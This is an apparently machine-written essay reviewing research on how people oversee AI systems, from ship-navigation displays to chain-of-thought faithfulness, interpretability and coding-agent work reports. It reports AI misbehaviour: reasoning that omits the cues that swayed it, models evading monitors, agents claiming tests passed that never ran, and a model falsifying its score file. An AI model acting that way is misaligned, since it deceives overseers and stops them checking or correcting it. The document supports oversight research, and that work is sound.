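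The students did not ask for much more information when the stakes were higher. In the first experiment, a wrong choice in a mission marked high-risk cost them more of their bonus, but they chose the fuller display in 40 per cent of these missions and 37 per cent of the low-risk ones, a difference that could be due to chance. Losing part of a small bonus matters far less than causing a collision, but the result is still a reason not to assume that an operator will look more closely when a mistake would be more serious.

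Letting the operator choose when to see information also depends on her knowing when she needs it. A turn into water that looks empty seems easy, so she may not ask for details even though the system has missed a kayak. If she then hits it, the shipowner can say that the information was one click away. The system should therefore display warnings about hidden weaknesses, such as a degraded camera, without waiting for a request.

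### Letting the system choose

The system could instead adjust how much it shows. For *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020) built an aid that changes its display according to its estimate of the user's trust and workload. In their online game, participants had to search 15 buildings, any of which might contain gunmen, as quickly as possible. Searching in heavy armour took 7 seconds and was always safe. Light armour took 3 seconds, but participants lost another 20 if gunmen were inside. A robot that was right 70 per cent of the time advised them which to wear. Its report contained the recommendation alone, the recommendation with a bar showing the level of danger it had measured, or both plus seven thermal images from inside the building.

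The additional information was valuable because the recommendation alone was not reliable enough to follow. Gunmen were present half the time, so when the robot reported an empty building, there was a 30 per cent chance that it was wrong. Light armour would add an average of 9 seconds (0.7 × 3 + 0.3 × 23), compared with 7 for heavy armour. A participant who knew these odds but saw only the recommendation would do best to wear heavy armour every time.

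The system cannot observe trust or workload directly, so it treats each as a hidden state that is either high or low. It estimates trust from whether the participant follows the advice, and workload from how long they take to decide. After each decision it updates its estimate:

*b′*(*s′*) ∝ *p*(*o* | *s′*) × Σ *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) *b*(*s*)

Here *b*(*s*) is the old probability of each state *s*, and *b′*(*s′*) is the new one. The sum over the old states accounts for changes in trust or workload since the last decision. Those changes depend on *a*, which covers the recommendation, the display and whether the previous recommendation was right. The factor *p*(*o* | *s′*) is the probability of the participant's response *o* in each new state.

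In the fitted model, a participant has an 87 per cent probability of starting with high trust. Participants with high trust reject advice about 2 per cent of the time, while those with low trust almost always reject it. If trust could not change between decisions, a single rejection would lower the probability of high trust from 87 to about 13 per cent.

The system then picks the display with the best expected reward:

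*R* = *ζR*<sub>T</sub> + (1 − *ζ*)*R*<sub>W</sub>

The first part, *R*<sub>T</sub>, penalises the time participants are expected to lose through their choice of armour, and *R*<sub>W</sub> penalises slow decisions. The designer sets the weight *ζ*. With *ζ* at 0.5, the system never showed the thermal images because they slowed people down too much. At 0.91 or 0.95, the system showed the images when it estimated that the participant very probably trusted it, to keep the participant from blindly following a wrong recommendation.

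Akash and colleagues tested the adaptive displays on two groups, with 100 and 97 participants after exclusions. Always showing the images gave the best decisions but the slowest responses. The adaptive displays fell between the fullest and briefest fixed displays on both measures, so adjusting the display lets a designer choose a compromise between speed and accuracy. The model may have been imperfect because it was fitted to people who saw one display throughout each mission, whereas the adaptive display could change from one building to the next.

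More basically, the model hardly distinguishes trust from agreement, so an operator who rejects a bad recommendation for a good reason appears to distrust the system. The system also chooses information partly for its effect on the operator. When the robot recommended heavy armour, the version with equal weights aimed to increase the participant's trust, because anyone who wrongly followed this advice lost only 4 seconds. On a ship, an operator under such a policy could be held accountable for a turn without knowing that the system had shortened its report because it estimated that she was busy. She should at least be able to see that the system has shortened the report and call up the rest.

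### Understanding and workload

Sanneman, Tucker and Shah (2023), in *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI*, describe the trade-off mathematically. Their method looks for a summary that is as simple as possible but still predicts what the user needs to know. Let *X* be the details of a situation, *Y* the value that the system places on it, and *Z* the summary. The method maximises

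*I*(*Y*; *Z*) − *β* *I*(*X*; *Z*)

where *I* measures, in bits, how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term is how informative the summary is about the system's values, and *I*(*X*; *Z*) is the summary's complexity. A larger *β* penalises complexity more, so the method groups more details together.

For example, suppose the ship's chart has eight equally common kinds of water. The system attaches no penalty to four of them, a small penalty to two and a large one to two. Reporting the exact kind takes 3 bits. Reporting only the penalty takes 1.5 bits on average, and the operator still learns whether it is zero, small or large. Merging the small and large penalties into "avoid" reduces this to 1 bit, but the operator can no longer tell which of these waters the ship might cross to get away from a ferry.

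Sanneman and colleagues tested whether these quantities correspond to what people experience. Participants learned an agent's reward function, the formula that scores the outcomes it seeks, from summaries of varying complexity. In one task the agent moved around a grid, and in the other it collected coloured samples. Workload was higher with more complex summaries in both tasks. When summaries predicted the rewards less accurately, participants had a poorer understanding of the features behind them. On a second measure of understanding, based on how the agent would act, this link appeared only in the grid task. The colour task used more complicated pictures, and the researchers conclude that designers must also take care over how they draw a summary.

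More information can also reduce workload, as it did in some of the display experiments. For example, if the display shows how close the ferry will pass, the operator no longer has to work it out from the radar.

### Accessible to whom?

The right amount of information differs between people and from one hour to the next. Sanneman and colleagues point out that it depends on a person's mental capacity and on the other tasks she has at that moment. Information is accessible to a particular operator only if:

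- it reaches her, on a screen she is watching and over a link that works;
- she knows the terms and symbols from training or experience;
- she can take it in with the attention her other tasks leave her;
- she can finish in time to use it.

The last condition can be checked by timing the operator. If she must send an order within four minutes to avoid a collision, and needs one minute to decide and send it, she has three minutes to find and understand the information. A page of reasons that takes her five minutes to read is not accessible, even if it is on her screen.

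Any trial of the display should therefore use the people who will be on duty, with their usual number of ships and at the hours they will work.

Information may also become inaccessible during a task, as traffic builds up or time runs short. Scali and Macredie propose in *Shared Mental Models as a Way of Managing Transparency* that the system should then switch to a more abstract description. In their example, an artificial navigator directs a human driver to a series of waypoints. When there are few waypoints, it gives the exact position of each and the planned order of visits. When many new ones arrive quickly, it shows only their density across the map and the exact position of the next one. The driver must have practised with both descriptions beforehand, and the navigator should make the switch clear.

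Scali and Macredie had not tested this proposal, and they acknowledge that a more abstract description loses detail. In a crowded strait, the shore operator's display might show only the density of traffic and the next vessel to avoid. This would be easier to read than fifty tracks, but it might not show a kayak that the system had detected. The display should therefore keep individual dangers visible when it simplifies the rest.

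### Recording the grounds when the decision is made

An operator who gives an account months later has more time to read, but she depends on what the system recorded. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (Lumbroso, 2026) proposes what such a record should contain, based on a distinction between two uses of language in delegation. Cybernetic language coordinates action and succeeds when the world comes to match the words, as when a ship turns after the order "Turn to starboard." Epistemic language, such as "The ferry will pass within half a mile," coordinates understanding. It succeeds when the words match the world and the hearer can check that they do.

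Both uses are legitimate. The danger, according to Lumbroso, is language that looks like an explanation but serves to win approval. The same sentence can serve either purpose, so an operator cannot tell which it serves from the wording alone. A display whose facts are chosen for their effect on her trust comes close to this, even if every fact is true.

Lumbroso wants the person who delegates and the agent to give each other reasons. The person should explain the purpose of an order so that the agent can tell which departures from its wording would serve that purpose. Suppose the scheduling office set its minimum speed so that the ship would reach the pilot station by six. A system that could use this reason might slow down for the ferry and make up the time later.

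In return, the agent should record the grounds of each consequential decision when it makes it. Lumbroso's format, ORRCF, has five parts, named after their initials. For the turn at ten past two, the record might read:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Options | Turn 20 degrees to starboard, slow down, or hold course |
| Recommendation and its author | Turn 20 degrees to starboard; collision-avoidance system |
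| Rationale | This ship must give way. Holding course would leave only 0.4 miles. The scheduling office's minimum speed, set at 23:15, rules out slowing down. |
| Confidence | High about the ferry. Low about small boats, because rain has degraded the cameras. |
| Falsifier | Without the minimum speed, the system would have slowed down instead. |

The falsifier is the condition that would have changed the decision. Lumbroso argues that if a record contains no such condition, and a reader cannot infer one from the reasons given, nobody can distinguish the decision from a rubber stamp. A log kept to satisfy a legal duty could list every event and still have this fault. Writers also tend to record the consequences of a mistake instead, as in all ten falsifiers examined in an audit of Lumbroso's own practice. An entry such as "If this is wrong, the ship will arrive late" omits what would have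 led the system to choose differently.

People who write their reasons after an accident, for an audience whose expectations they know, may defend their decision instead of explaining it. If the reasons are never recorded, they may be lost. Lumbroso gives the example of sentencing nonviolent offenders in Virginia, where a ticked box recommended an alternative punishment for low-risk defendants. Judges could ignore the recommendation without giving a reason, provided they stayed within the sentencing guidelines. Stevenson and Doleac found that Black defendants received sentences 12 to 24 per cent longer than white defendants with the same risk score. They could identify this pattern across many cases, but could not determine the reasons for any single sentence. Lumbroso accepts that the study does not show that written reasons would have reduced the disparity.

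The evidence that such records help is a set of examples, mostly from Lumbroso's own projects. In one public example, a draft record for software he maintains included a recommendation to turn off an option by default. A collaborator checked the code and found that the option had been off by default since 2022. Lumbroso withdrew the recommendation and kept the mistake in the record. The collaborator could check the stated reason, but Lumbroso does not claim that the format led to the discovery.

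He also proposes a reconstruction test for whether a record is informative. Someone who took no part in the decision reads only the record and predicts what the agent would do if a particular fact were different. The tester then runs the same version of the agent twice on the original instructions without showing it the record, once with the facts unchanged and once with that fact altered. In the ship example, the reader would predict that the system slows down if the minimum speed is removed. If it turns to starboard anyway, the falsifier may have had no bearing on the decision, or the new run may have lacked some of the original context.

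Lumbroso has not yet run this test on any of his cases, and the effort of writing and checking such records is also unmeasured. A successful test would show that the record predicts what the system does, but he does not claim that it would reveal what the system actually computed.

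## Whether the reasons shown are the real reasons

The record of the turn at ten past two lists a ferry and a minimum speed as the system's reasons. If the operator repeats them to the maritime authority, she is assuming that they caused the turn. Whether that assumption is justified depends on the kind of system that produced the reasons.

A rule-based planner compares manoeuvres using rules its engineers wrote, so the displayed reason can come straight from the calculation. The planner calculates that the ship will pass 0.4 miles from the ferry and rejects the present course because the minimum is 0.5, and the display shows both numbers. A designer can still leave a rule that mattered off the display, but an engineer can find the omission by comparing the display with the code.

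A learned system has no such rule to print, because its behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights adjusted in training. A language model can give a reason in words, but that reason is also an output of the model. Suppose the shipowner replaces the planner with an AI agent built on a language model. If asked why the ship turned, the agent might write that a ferry was crossing from starboard, because people usually give that reason for such a turn. It might write the same sentence even if something else had caused the turn. This makes the reasoning criterion, level 2 of the SAT model, much harder to meet.

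Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This text can affect the answer, because the model produces each new word from the words before it. But the model also does a great deal of calculation for each word, none of which has to appear in the text. The operator may not see the original text either. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four things an overseer might examine: the internal computation, the raw reasoning, the provider's summary of it, and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For example, a summary may leave out hesitations that would have shown the operator how doubtful the conclusion was.

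### Faithful reasons and plausible ones

A reason is faithful if it reflects what produced the output, and plausible if it convinces a reader. It can be either one without the other. The crossing ferry is a plausible reason for a turn to starboard, but it is unfaithful if the agent turned because a message from the scheduling office suggested it. The wolf classifier's faithful reason, snow in the picture, would have sounded absurd.

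*Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) describes three ways written reasoning can be unfaithful, and no single test detects all three. The model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that writing allows, although the words reflect little of it. Or it may carry information in its choice or order of words that a human reader would not notice (steganography).

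### Planting a cue

The most common test looks for influences that the reasoning leaves out:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again, with a cue that points to a different answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) used the sentence "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is", followed by an option chosen at random from those the model had not picked.
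3. They keep only the questions on which the model switched to the suggested answer, since the cue probably caused the switch.
4. They count how often the written reasoning for these questions mentions the cue.

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (not the group behind SAT) ran a version of this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39 per cent. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) used the same six kinds of cue with 498 questions on 12 models whose weights are public. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7 per cent for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model family and training method predicted the rate better than size did.

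Another of Young's results is more worrying for the operator. By a keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of the reasoning texts acknowledged the cue, but only 28.6 per cent of the answers that followed them did. A keyword count is crude, since a text can mention a cue without treating it as a reason, but a gap this large suggests that an operator who reads only the final explanation will miss influences that the model wrote down in its reasoning.

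The percentages depend heavily on the scoring method. In earlier work, Young scored the same 10,276 cases with three methods, and the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. The higher 2026 figures are therefore weak evidence that models have become more faithful since 2025.

Researchers also disagree about what the test measures. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain of thought can be faithful without mentioning the cue. For example, the cue might prompt the model to look for an argument that then decides the answer, in which case the text omits only what prompted the search. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can also give different answers to an identical question by chance, so a switch in a single run may have nothing to do with the cue. Researchers can reduce this problem by asking each question many times with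 and without the cue.

### Altering the written reasoning

The other main test is to change the model's written reasoning, have the model answer from the altered version, and compare that answer with the original. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham and colleagues cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes and paraphrased it. They found that the effect on the answer varied widely between tasks, so a good result on one task is weak evidence about another.

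On the ship, an engineer could change "0.4 miles" to "1.4 miles" in the agent's reasoning and let it continue. If the agent still orders the turn, the written distance may have played no part in the decision, or the agent may have checked the number against the radar data and corrected it, as the operator would want. If the agent holds its course, the text influences the action, though this doesn't prove that the text is complete.

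Paraphrasing a model's stated reasoning can test it for hidden information. If the new version means the same to a human reader but the model then does worse, the original wording probably carried information that the reader could not see.

### Predicting what the system will do next

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict the model's behaviour in similar cases. If the agent turned because the ferry would have passed within half a mile, the operator should expect it to hold its course for a ferry that will pass at 0.8 miles.

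In their experiment, a second model saw a question, the first model's answer and a slightly different question, and predicted the first model's answer to the new one. It did this once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

*NSG* = (*A*<sub>with</sub> − *A*<sub>without</sub>) / (1 − *A*<sub>without</sub>)

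where *A* is the accuracy of the predictions. If an explanation raises accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent, it has achieved 10 of a possible 30 points, and the score is 0.33.

Across 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the scores ranged from 0.11 to 0.37. A model's own explanations also helped the predicting models more than explanations written by another model, even a stronger one, that had given the same answer. This suggests that a model's explanation contains some information about the model that an outsider lacks. However, 5 to 15 per cent of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning they led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

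A good score does not prove that the stated reason caused the answer, because a reason that is only correlated with the real one would also improve predictions. But better predictions are a large part of what the operator wants from an explanation.

### Monitoring by reading the reasoning

An overseer may not need a complete explanation if the reasoning gives her enough to notice misconduct. Researchers call this monitorability, and Li and colleagues show that it needs separate evidence. They gave a jury of three language models some computer code, another model's analysis of its security, and the reference answer, and asked the jury to rate the analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. For one model's analyses, the jury matched the human rating 42 per cent of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched it 53 per cent of the time. Unfaithful reasoning cannot explain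 the jury's failure, because judging an analysis against a reference answer does not depend on where the analysis came from.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, reports that the model is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and has more control over what appears in its written reasoning. Most of the evidence comes from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring, and OpenAI also reports that Astra is less likely to violate safety and security restrictions. OpenAI nevertheless concludes that auditors need methods beyond reading the chain of thought.

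Davies and Bearman report that Google DeepMind also describes its latest model, Gemini 4 Argon, as harder to monitor than earlier ones, though its reasoning is still legible and informative. They audited the disclosures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind and found that none reports results from a full set of faithfulness tests. A shipowner therefore cannot look up how faithful a model's reasoning is before buying a system built on it.

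The trend may continue for commercial reasons, because a model can be more efficient when it doesn't write out all its reasoning. Several safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they feared Astra's reported design would set a precedent and eventually lead to models whose reasoning nobody can read.

### Plans, actions and reports

An AI agent's account of what it did is easier to check than its account of why, because the software around the agent records every action. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) examines 5,851 sessions in which developers gave work to coding agents. It compares the agents' stated plans, the logs of their 355,942 tool calls (such as reading a file or running a command), and their final messages to the developers.

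The final reports mentioned about one action in eleven. This is partly inevitable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. But a language model given only the report scored just 0.20 at reconstructing the types of action, where 1 is a perfect match. Reports were almost as complete in sessions where the developer later had to correct the work, so an incomplete report is not a useful warning that the work needs correcting.

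Agents abandoned 27.7 per cent of their planned steps on average. To see whether reports followed the plan or the work, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich turned each plan, log and report into a sequence of action types. They measured the share of the report's sequence that appeared, in order, in the plan, and subtracted the share that appeared, in order, in the log. A positive result means the report is closer to the plan. For example, if an agent plans to read, write and test, skips the test, and still reports all three steps, the whole report matches the plan and two thirds of it matches the log, so the result is one third.

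The median result was zero, so reports did not generally fit the plan better than the log did. However, the further the work departed from the plan, the more closely the report tended to fit the plan relative to the log, with a correlation of 0.55. Part of this pattern is arithmetic, because when the log contains every planned step in order, a report cannot fit the plan any better and the result cannot be positive. The correlation therefore probably exaggerates how far agents rewrite their work in reports to match their plans.

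The study also tried to measure false claims, but its method failed. A language model classified 67 per cent of a sample of claims as supported by the log, but a human coder found support for only 36 per cent. One report contained the claim that all tests had passed, although the agent had searched the test files without running them. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich draw no conclusion about how common such claims are.

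In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37 per cent of 435 reports from the same collection of sessions. One author checked the reports against the records and another verified the results. In a separate set of claims that users had challenged, most of the errors overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result and reported "Done". It had completed each step it described, but it had sent the work to the wrong place, so the developer did not have what she had asked for.

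An automated detector that compared each claim with the log caught 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, and 91 per cent of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. An operator could use a similar check on an agent's account of what it did, but not on its account of why, because a log of actions does not contain the reasons for them.

### Reading the internal representations

Interpretability researchers look for a model's reasons in its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a method that finds, for each word in the model's vocabulary, the activation pattern that makes the model more likely to produce that word later. Researchers can then list the words whose patterns are active at a given moment.

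Researchers gave the model Claude the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's internal pattern for "spider" became active, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced it with the pattern for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. This is better evidence of how the model reached its answer than a written explanation, because the researchers changed the supposed cause and the answer changed with it.

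In a test before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the model was supposed to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file that held the score. The model's internal pattern for "manipulation" was active as it wrote the false values. A log would have shown the edit, but the internal pattern adds evidence that it wasn't an innocent mistake.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduced another method, which produces whole sentences. One model describes an activation in words, and a second tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards descriptions that allow an accurate reconstruction. Anthropic tried this on a model it had given a hidden motive. Auditors who used the descriptions identified the motive in 12 to 15 per cent of attempts, compared with less than 3 per cent for auditors with other tools.

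These descriptions can themselves be unfaithful. They sometimes mention details that were never in the text, and *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that the rate of such false claims does not fall with training. A description may also be good enough to rebuild an activation without revealing what the activation does, as the title of *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) objects. Anthropic advises looking for recurring themes instead of trusting single statements, and confirming those themes by other means.

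The shore operator could use very little of this during a watch. The sentence-producing method generates hundreds of words or word fragments for each activation, which makes it impractical for a long record. Seeing "ferry" on a list of active words would not tell her that the ferry was the reason for the turn, unless someone also ran the replacement experiment. The methods are more useful before a voyage, when an auditor could look for hidden influences, and after an accident, when engineers could rerun the saved inputs. Both uses require access to the model's weights. Anthropic has released code and demonstrations for open-weight models, so a shipowner whose agent runs on such a model could commission these tests, but one whose agent runs on a closed model depends on the provider for them.

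### Causes or justifications

If the causes are so hard to establish, accountability might rest on justification instead. A justification consists of facts and rules that make an action right, whatever produced it. The maritime authority can use its own radar records to check whether the ferry was crossing from starboard, the collision rules to check whether the ship had to give way, and the chart to check whether a larger turn would have led into shallow water. If all of this is true, the turn was right even if the agent's stated reason was not its real one.

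This standard also suits the operator's position. She is accountable for letting the turn stand, and her reasons for doing so were what she knew and checked that night. The model's internal calculation could not have been one of those reasons, so it would be unfair to require her to provide it.

But a justification is only as reliable as the check on it. The 225 passing tests were checkable evidence, but they did not establish that the work had reached the right place. A system can also report only the facts that favour its decision. Everything it reports about the ferry may be true even if the new course leads towards a kayak, so whoever checks the justification also has to look for facts against the turn.

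Sometimes the complaint is about what actually caused the decision. Suppose rating software rejects a job applicant, and the employer correctly points out that she lacks a qualification. If the software actually marked her down for her surname and accepted others without the qualification, she has been wronged, no matter how sound the stated reason is.

Knowing what caused a decision also helps a supervisor predict the next one. Mayne and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a vehicle would kill four men if it continued and four women if it swerved. The model chose to continue, citing a principle of not actively intervening. When the genders were swapped, it chose to swerve. The principle is a reasonable justification for the first choice, but anyone who used it to predict the second would have been wrong. The model answered each question only once, so chance could explain the reversal,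 but a supervisor would have to rule that out before relying on the principle again.

A checkable justification can therefore be enough to account for a single action that harmed nobody and treated nobody unfairly. Justifying the decision to keep delegating takes more, because that decision depends on what the system will do when the facts change, but nobody has to trace every calculation. As in Lumbroso's reconstruction test, the shipowner can remove the ferry, the minimum speed or the scheduling office's message, rerun the agent many times for each, and see which removal changes the turn. It is fairer to expect these tests from the shipowner and his supplier than from the operator, since they chose and built the system and have the time and access to test it.

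The display should show the operator the two kinds of reason separately. The ferry's distance could appear with its source, such as the radar, so that she can check it. The agent's explanation for turning could appear beside it, marked as the agent's own account, with the results of any tests of how well such accounts predict what the agent does.

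## How people supervise AI agents in practice

The operators in the display experiments supervised systems built for one kind of task, whereas someone who delegates to an AI agent may ask it to write a program and later to plan a museum visit. She is usually both its user and its only supervisor, often without training in supervision. The agent's finished work tends to look right, and she has to decide how long to spend checking it.

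### When developers check

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) draws on interviews in July and August 2025 with 17 developers who regularly used coding agents at work. It describes four forms of oversight. Before giving the agent a task, developers set general limits, such as a list of things it must never delete. They then draft a plan with the agent and break the task into small pieces. While the agent works, they can follow its log and stop it. Afterwards, they read and test the result.

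The developers spent most of their effort on planning and reviewing, and rarely watched an agent work. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest that the tasks were small and ended too quickly to need watching. That explanation would not apply to an agent that works alone for hours. Correcting an agent halfway through was also unreliable, and one developer preferred to stop it, rewrite the instructions and start again. These developers had arrived at something like Miller's displaced transparency without anyone designing it for them.

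Reviewing was hard because they had not written the code, and because each correction could change other parts of it, so they had to read everything again. One developer still approved every line, knowing that colleagues would ask how the code worked. Most relied on shortcuts, which amount to four rules of thumb:

- If the plan is good, the agent's work is good.
- If the code passes its tests, it is correct.
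- A quick look will reveal any problem.
- In an unfamiliar area, it is reasonable to trust the agent.

The first rule is risky because agents often depart from their plans, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found. The last rule removes the check where the developer most needs it. One developer who was new to the programming language Go read every line of a feature written in it, thought it looked fine, and released it. Another gave two agents the same task and had more confidence when they agreed, although two agents can make the same mistake.

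Dhanorkar and colleagues regard the shortcuts as necessary adaptations to having too much to read. Their interviews cannot show how often the shortcuts fail. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the researchers' company. All 17 used agents frequently, so less experienced people may do worse.

### Code that passes its tests

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) have since tested the rule about passing tests directly. In *Looks Fine to Me*, they asked 36 people, most with intermediate Python skills, to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent wrote correct code for one task, code with a silent defect for another, and code that visibly failed for the third.

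Participants had to run automatic checks before handing in each solution, and the instructions warned them that the checks covered only basic functions. Code with a silent defect passed the checks but broke one of the task's requirements, while code with a visible failure did not pass, and a comment explained the problem.

In one task, the agent had to total a customer's charges, but its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A participant could expose the defect by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should leave a balance of zero. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily reveal it.

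Participants fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks, or 39 per cent. On 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 per cent), they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. In the first round, they were almost as confident in solutions they had not fixed (4.12 on average) as in those they had (4.30).

To describe this mismatch, Dissanayake and colleagues separate three kinds of oversight:

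- Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully a person thinks she checked the work. They measured it by asking for ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- Behavioural oversight is what she can be seen doing to find evidence, such as reading the code, returning to the requirements, running tests or questioning the agent.
- Effective oversight is whether her checking found and corrected the defect.

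Participants did a good deal of behavioural oversight. In 65 of the 71 tasks, they did something beyond running the compulsory checks. Most of the failures came later, as the researchers showed by following each attempt through a series of steps:

| What the participant did | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) | Both rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made some additional check | 33 | 32 | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 18 | 22 | 40 |
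| Produced evidence that revealed the defect | 15 | 20 | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 11 | 19 | 30 |
| Fixed it, including two fixed by other routes | 10 | 18 | 28 |

Many participants stopped at a general check, such as asking the agent to look over its own code. In five tasks, participants produced output that revealed the defect but did not realise what it meant. They already had the requirements, the full code and a way to run it, so more information would not have helped much. They needed to know what the passing checks had left untested. One participant noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the code ignored capital letters, tried it, and found the defect.

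Dissanayake and colleagues therefore suggest that future systems show what a passed check establishes and which requirements it does not cover. They have not yet tested the idea.

Participants' ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their ratings of confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. The sixteen participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness an average of 0.93 points higher on the task where they caught it. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they recognised the defect (10.8 minutes compared with 5.8), though some of that time probably went on repairs. They spent a larger share of their time on these tasks without typing, presumably reading or thinking, which an employer who measured diligence by keystrokes would miss. Eye movements and heart measurements did not reliably show whether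 someone was about to miss a defect.

Participants fixed 28 per cent of silent defects in the first round and 51 per cent in the second. They made additional checks about equally often in both rounds, so the improvement came from better checks. Practice may explain some of it, but participants also saw between the rounds how their first three solutions had done. One said that failing a task had made them suspect a trap in the questions. In ordinary work, nobody tells developers which of their last three approvals were mistakes, so the second round may be a better guide to what feedback could achieve than to what people usually do.

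Participants seemed to become more careful after a visible failure, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects (50 per cent) that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 (9.1 per cent) when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people. It is also far below the 39 per cent fixed when no visible failure had yet occurred in the round. If the effect of the failure had worn off, the rate would have returned to about that level, not fallen below it. The two groups contain 13 fixes, but the paper's overall rate for silent defects after a visible failure implies 14, and one more fix in the smaller group would double its rate. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive.

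The overall rate of 39 per cent also depends on the defects chosen for the study. Participants fixed the hardest one in 8 per cent of attempts and the refund error in 75 per cent. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Beginners fixed 17 per cent of silent defects and advanced programmers 57 per cent, which supports Bainbridge's point that a supervisor needs the skills of the job. A third of the tasks contained a silent defect, so participants in the second round had good reason to be suspicious. If such defects were rarer, people would probably miss a larger share of them.

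### Answers from a web agent

Most people who use agents cannot read code, but they can be asked to check an agent's answer to a question. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of this kind of checking with Magentic-UI, an agent that operates a web browser and shows its plan, a description of each action, summaries and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

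In the first study, participants gave the agent tasks and could correct it as it worked. One task was to calculate how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent had not found the children's price and had estimated it instead. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the right answer. The trace contained the information, but participants found it long and repetitive.

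The agent had also decided whether the family lived in Washington State, which affects the price. It assumed they were not residents when pricing the aquarium, where claiming residency required ticking a box, but assumed they were when pricing a children's museum that listed all its prices on one page. A human assistant would probably have asked. Most participants never learned that the agent had made this choice, although they would have had to explain the family's budget.

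For the second study, the researchers designed three shorter displays. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps, and another was a paragraph with links from its claims to screenshots. The third, called a specification, listed the agent's assumptions and the requirements for a correct answer, with a tick beside each requirement the agent had met. Participants then judged whether finished answers were right.

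When the agent's answer was wrong, people judged it correctly 39 per cent of the time with the flowchart, 52 per cent with the linked paragraph and 65 per cent with the specification. Those who accepted wrong answers often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. A sensible sequence of steps is weak evidence that the answer is right, because the agent can carry out any step badly. The specification also took the longest to use, nearly nine minutes per task compared with about six and a half for the others. Each display came with different tasks, which may explain some of the differences.

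The third study tested an improved display that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the trace, and marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted. Participants judged four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half of the answers were wrong.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 35 of 48 (73%) | 37 of 48 (77%) |
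| Average time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.17 | 4.60 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display saved time and raised participants' confidence, most of all when they were wrong. Their accuracy changed little, so perceived oversight improved more than effective oversight. The study was small, and its results are compatible with anything from a moderate loss of accuracy to a large gain. The rise in misplaced confidence could be anywhere from almost nothing to very large.

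The ticks may have contributed. The researchers prepared them by hand from the agent's own account, so a requirement the agent wrongly claimed to have met still got a green tick. Some participants also wanted to know what the agent had failed to look for, since they could check whether a fact was right but not whether the search was complete.

People's standards also changed as they worked. One participant saw that the agent had found five of six recipes and decided that was good enough. Others changed the task after seeing what was available. Such changes are normal in delegation, but they limit what an agent can settle with its user in advance. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite research by He and colleagues in which involving users in an agent's planning did not lead to appropriate trust.

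### Diagrams, maps and cues

*From Review to Reuse* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results with a different display. Its tool, Trace2Flow, turns an agent's trace into a diagram after the agent has finished. Each box is one operation, and the arrows show which results passed from one operation to another. A user can open a box to see its inputs and outputs, or run that step again.

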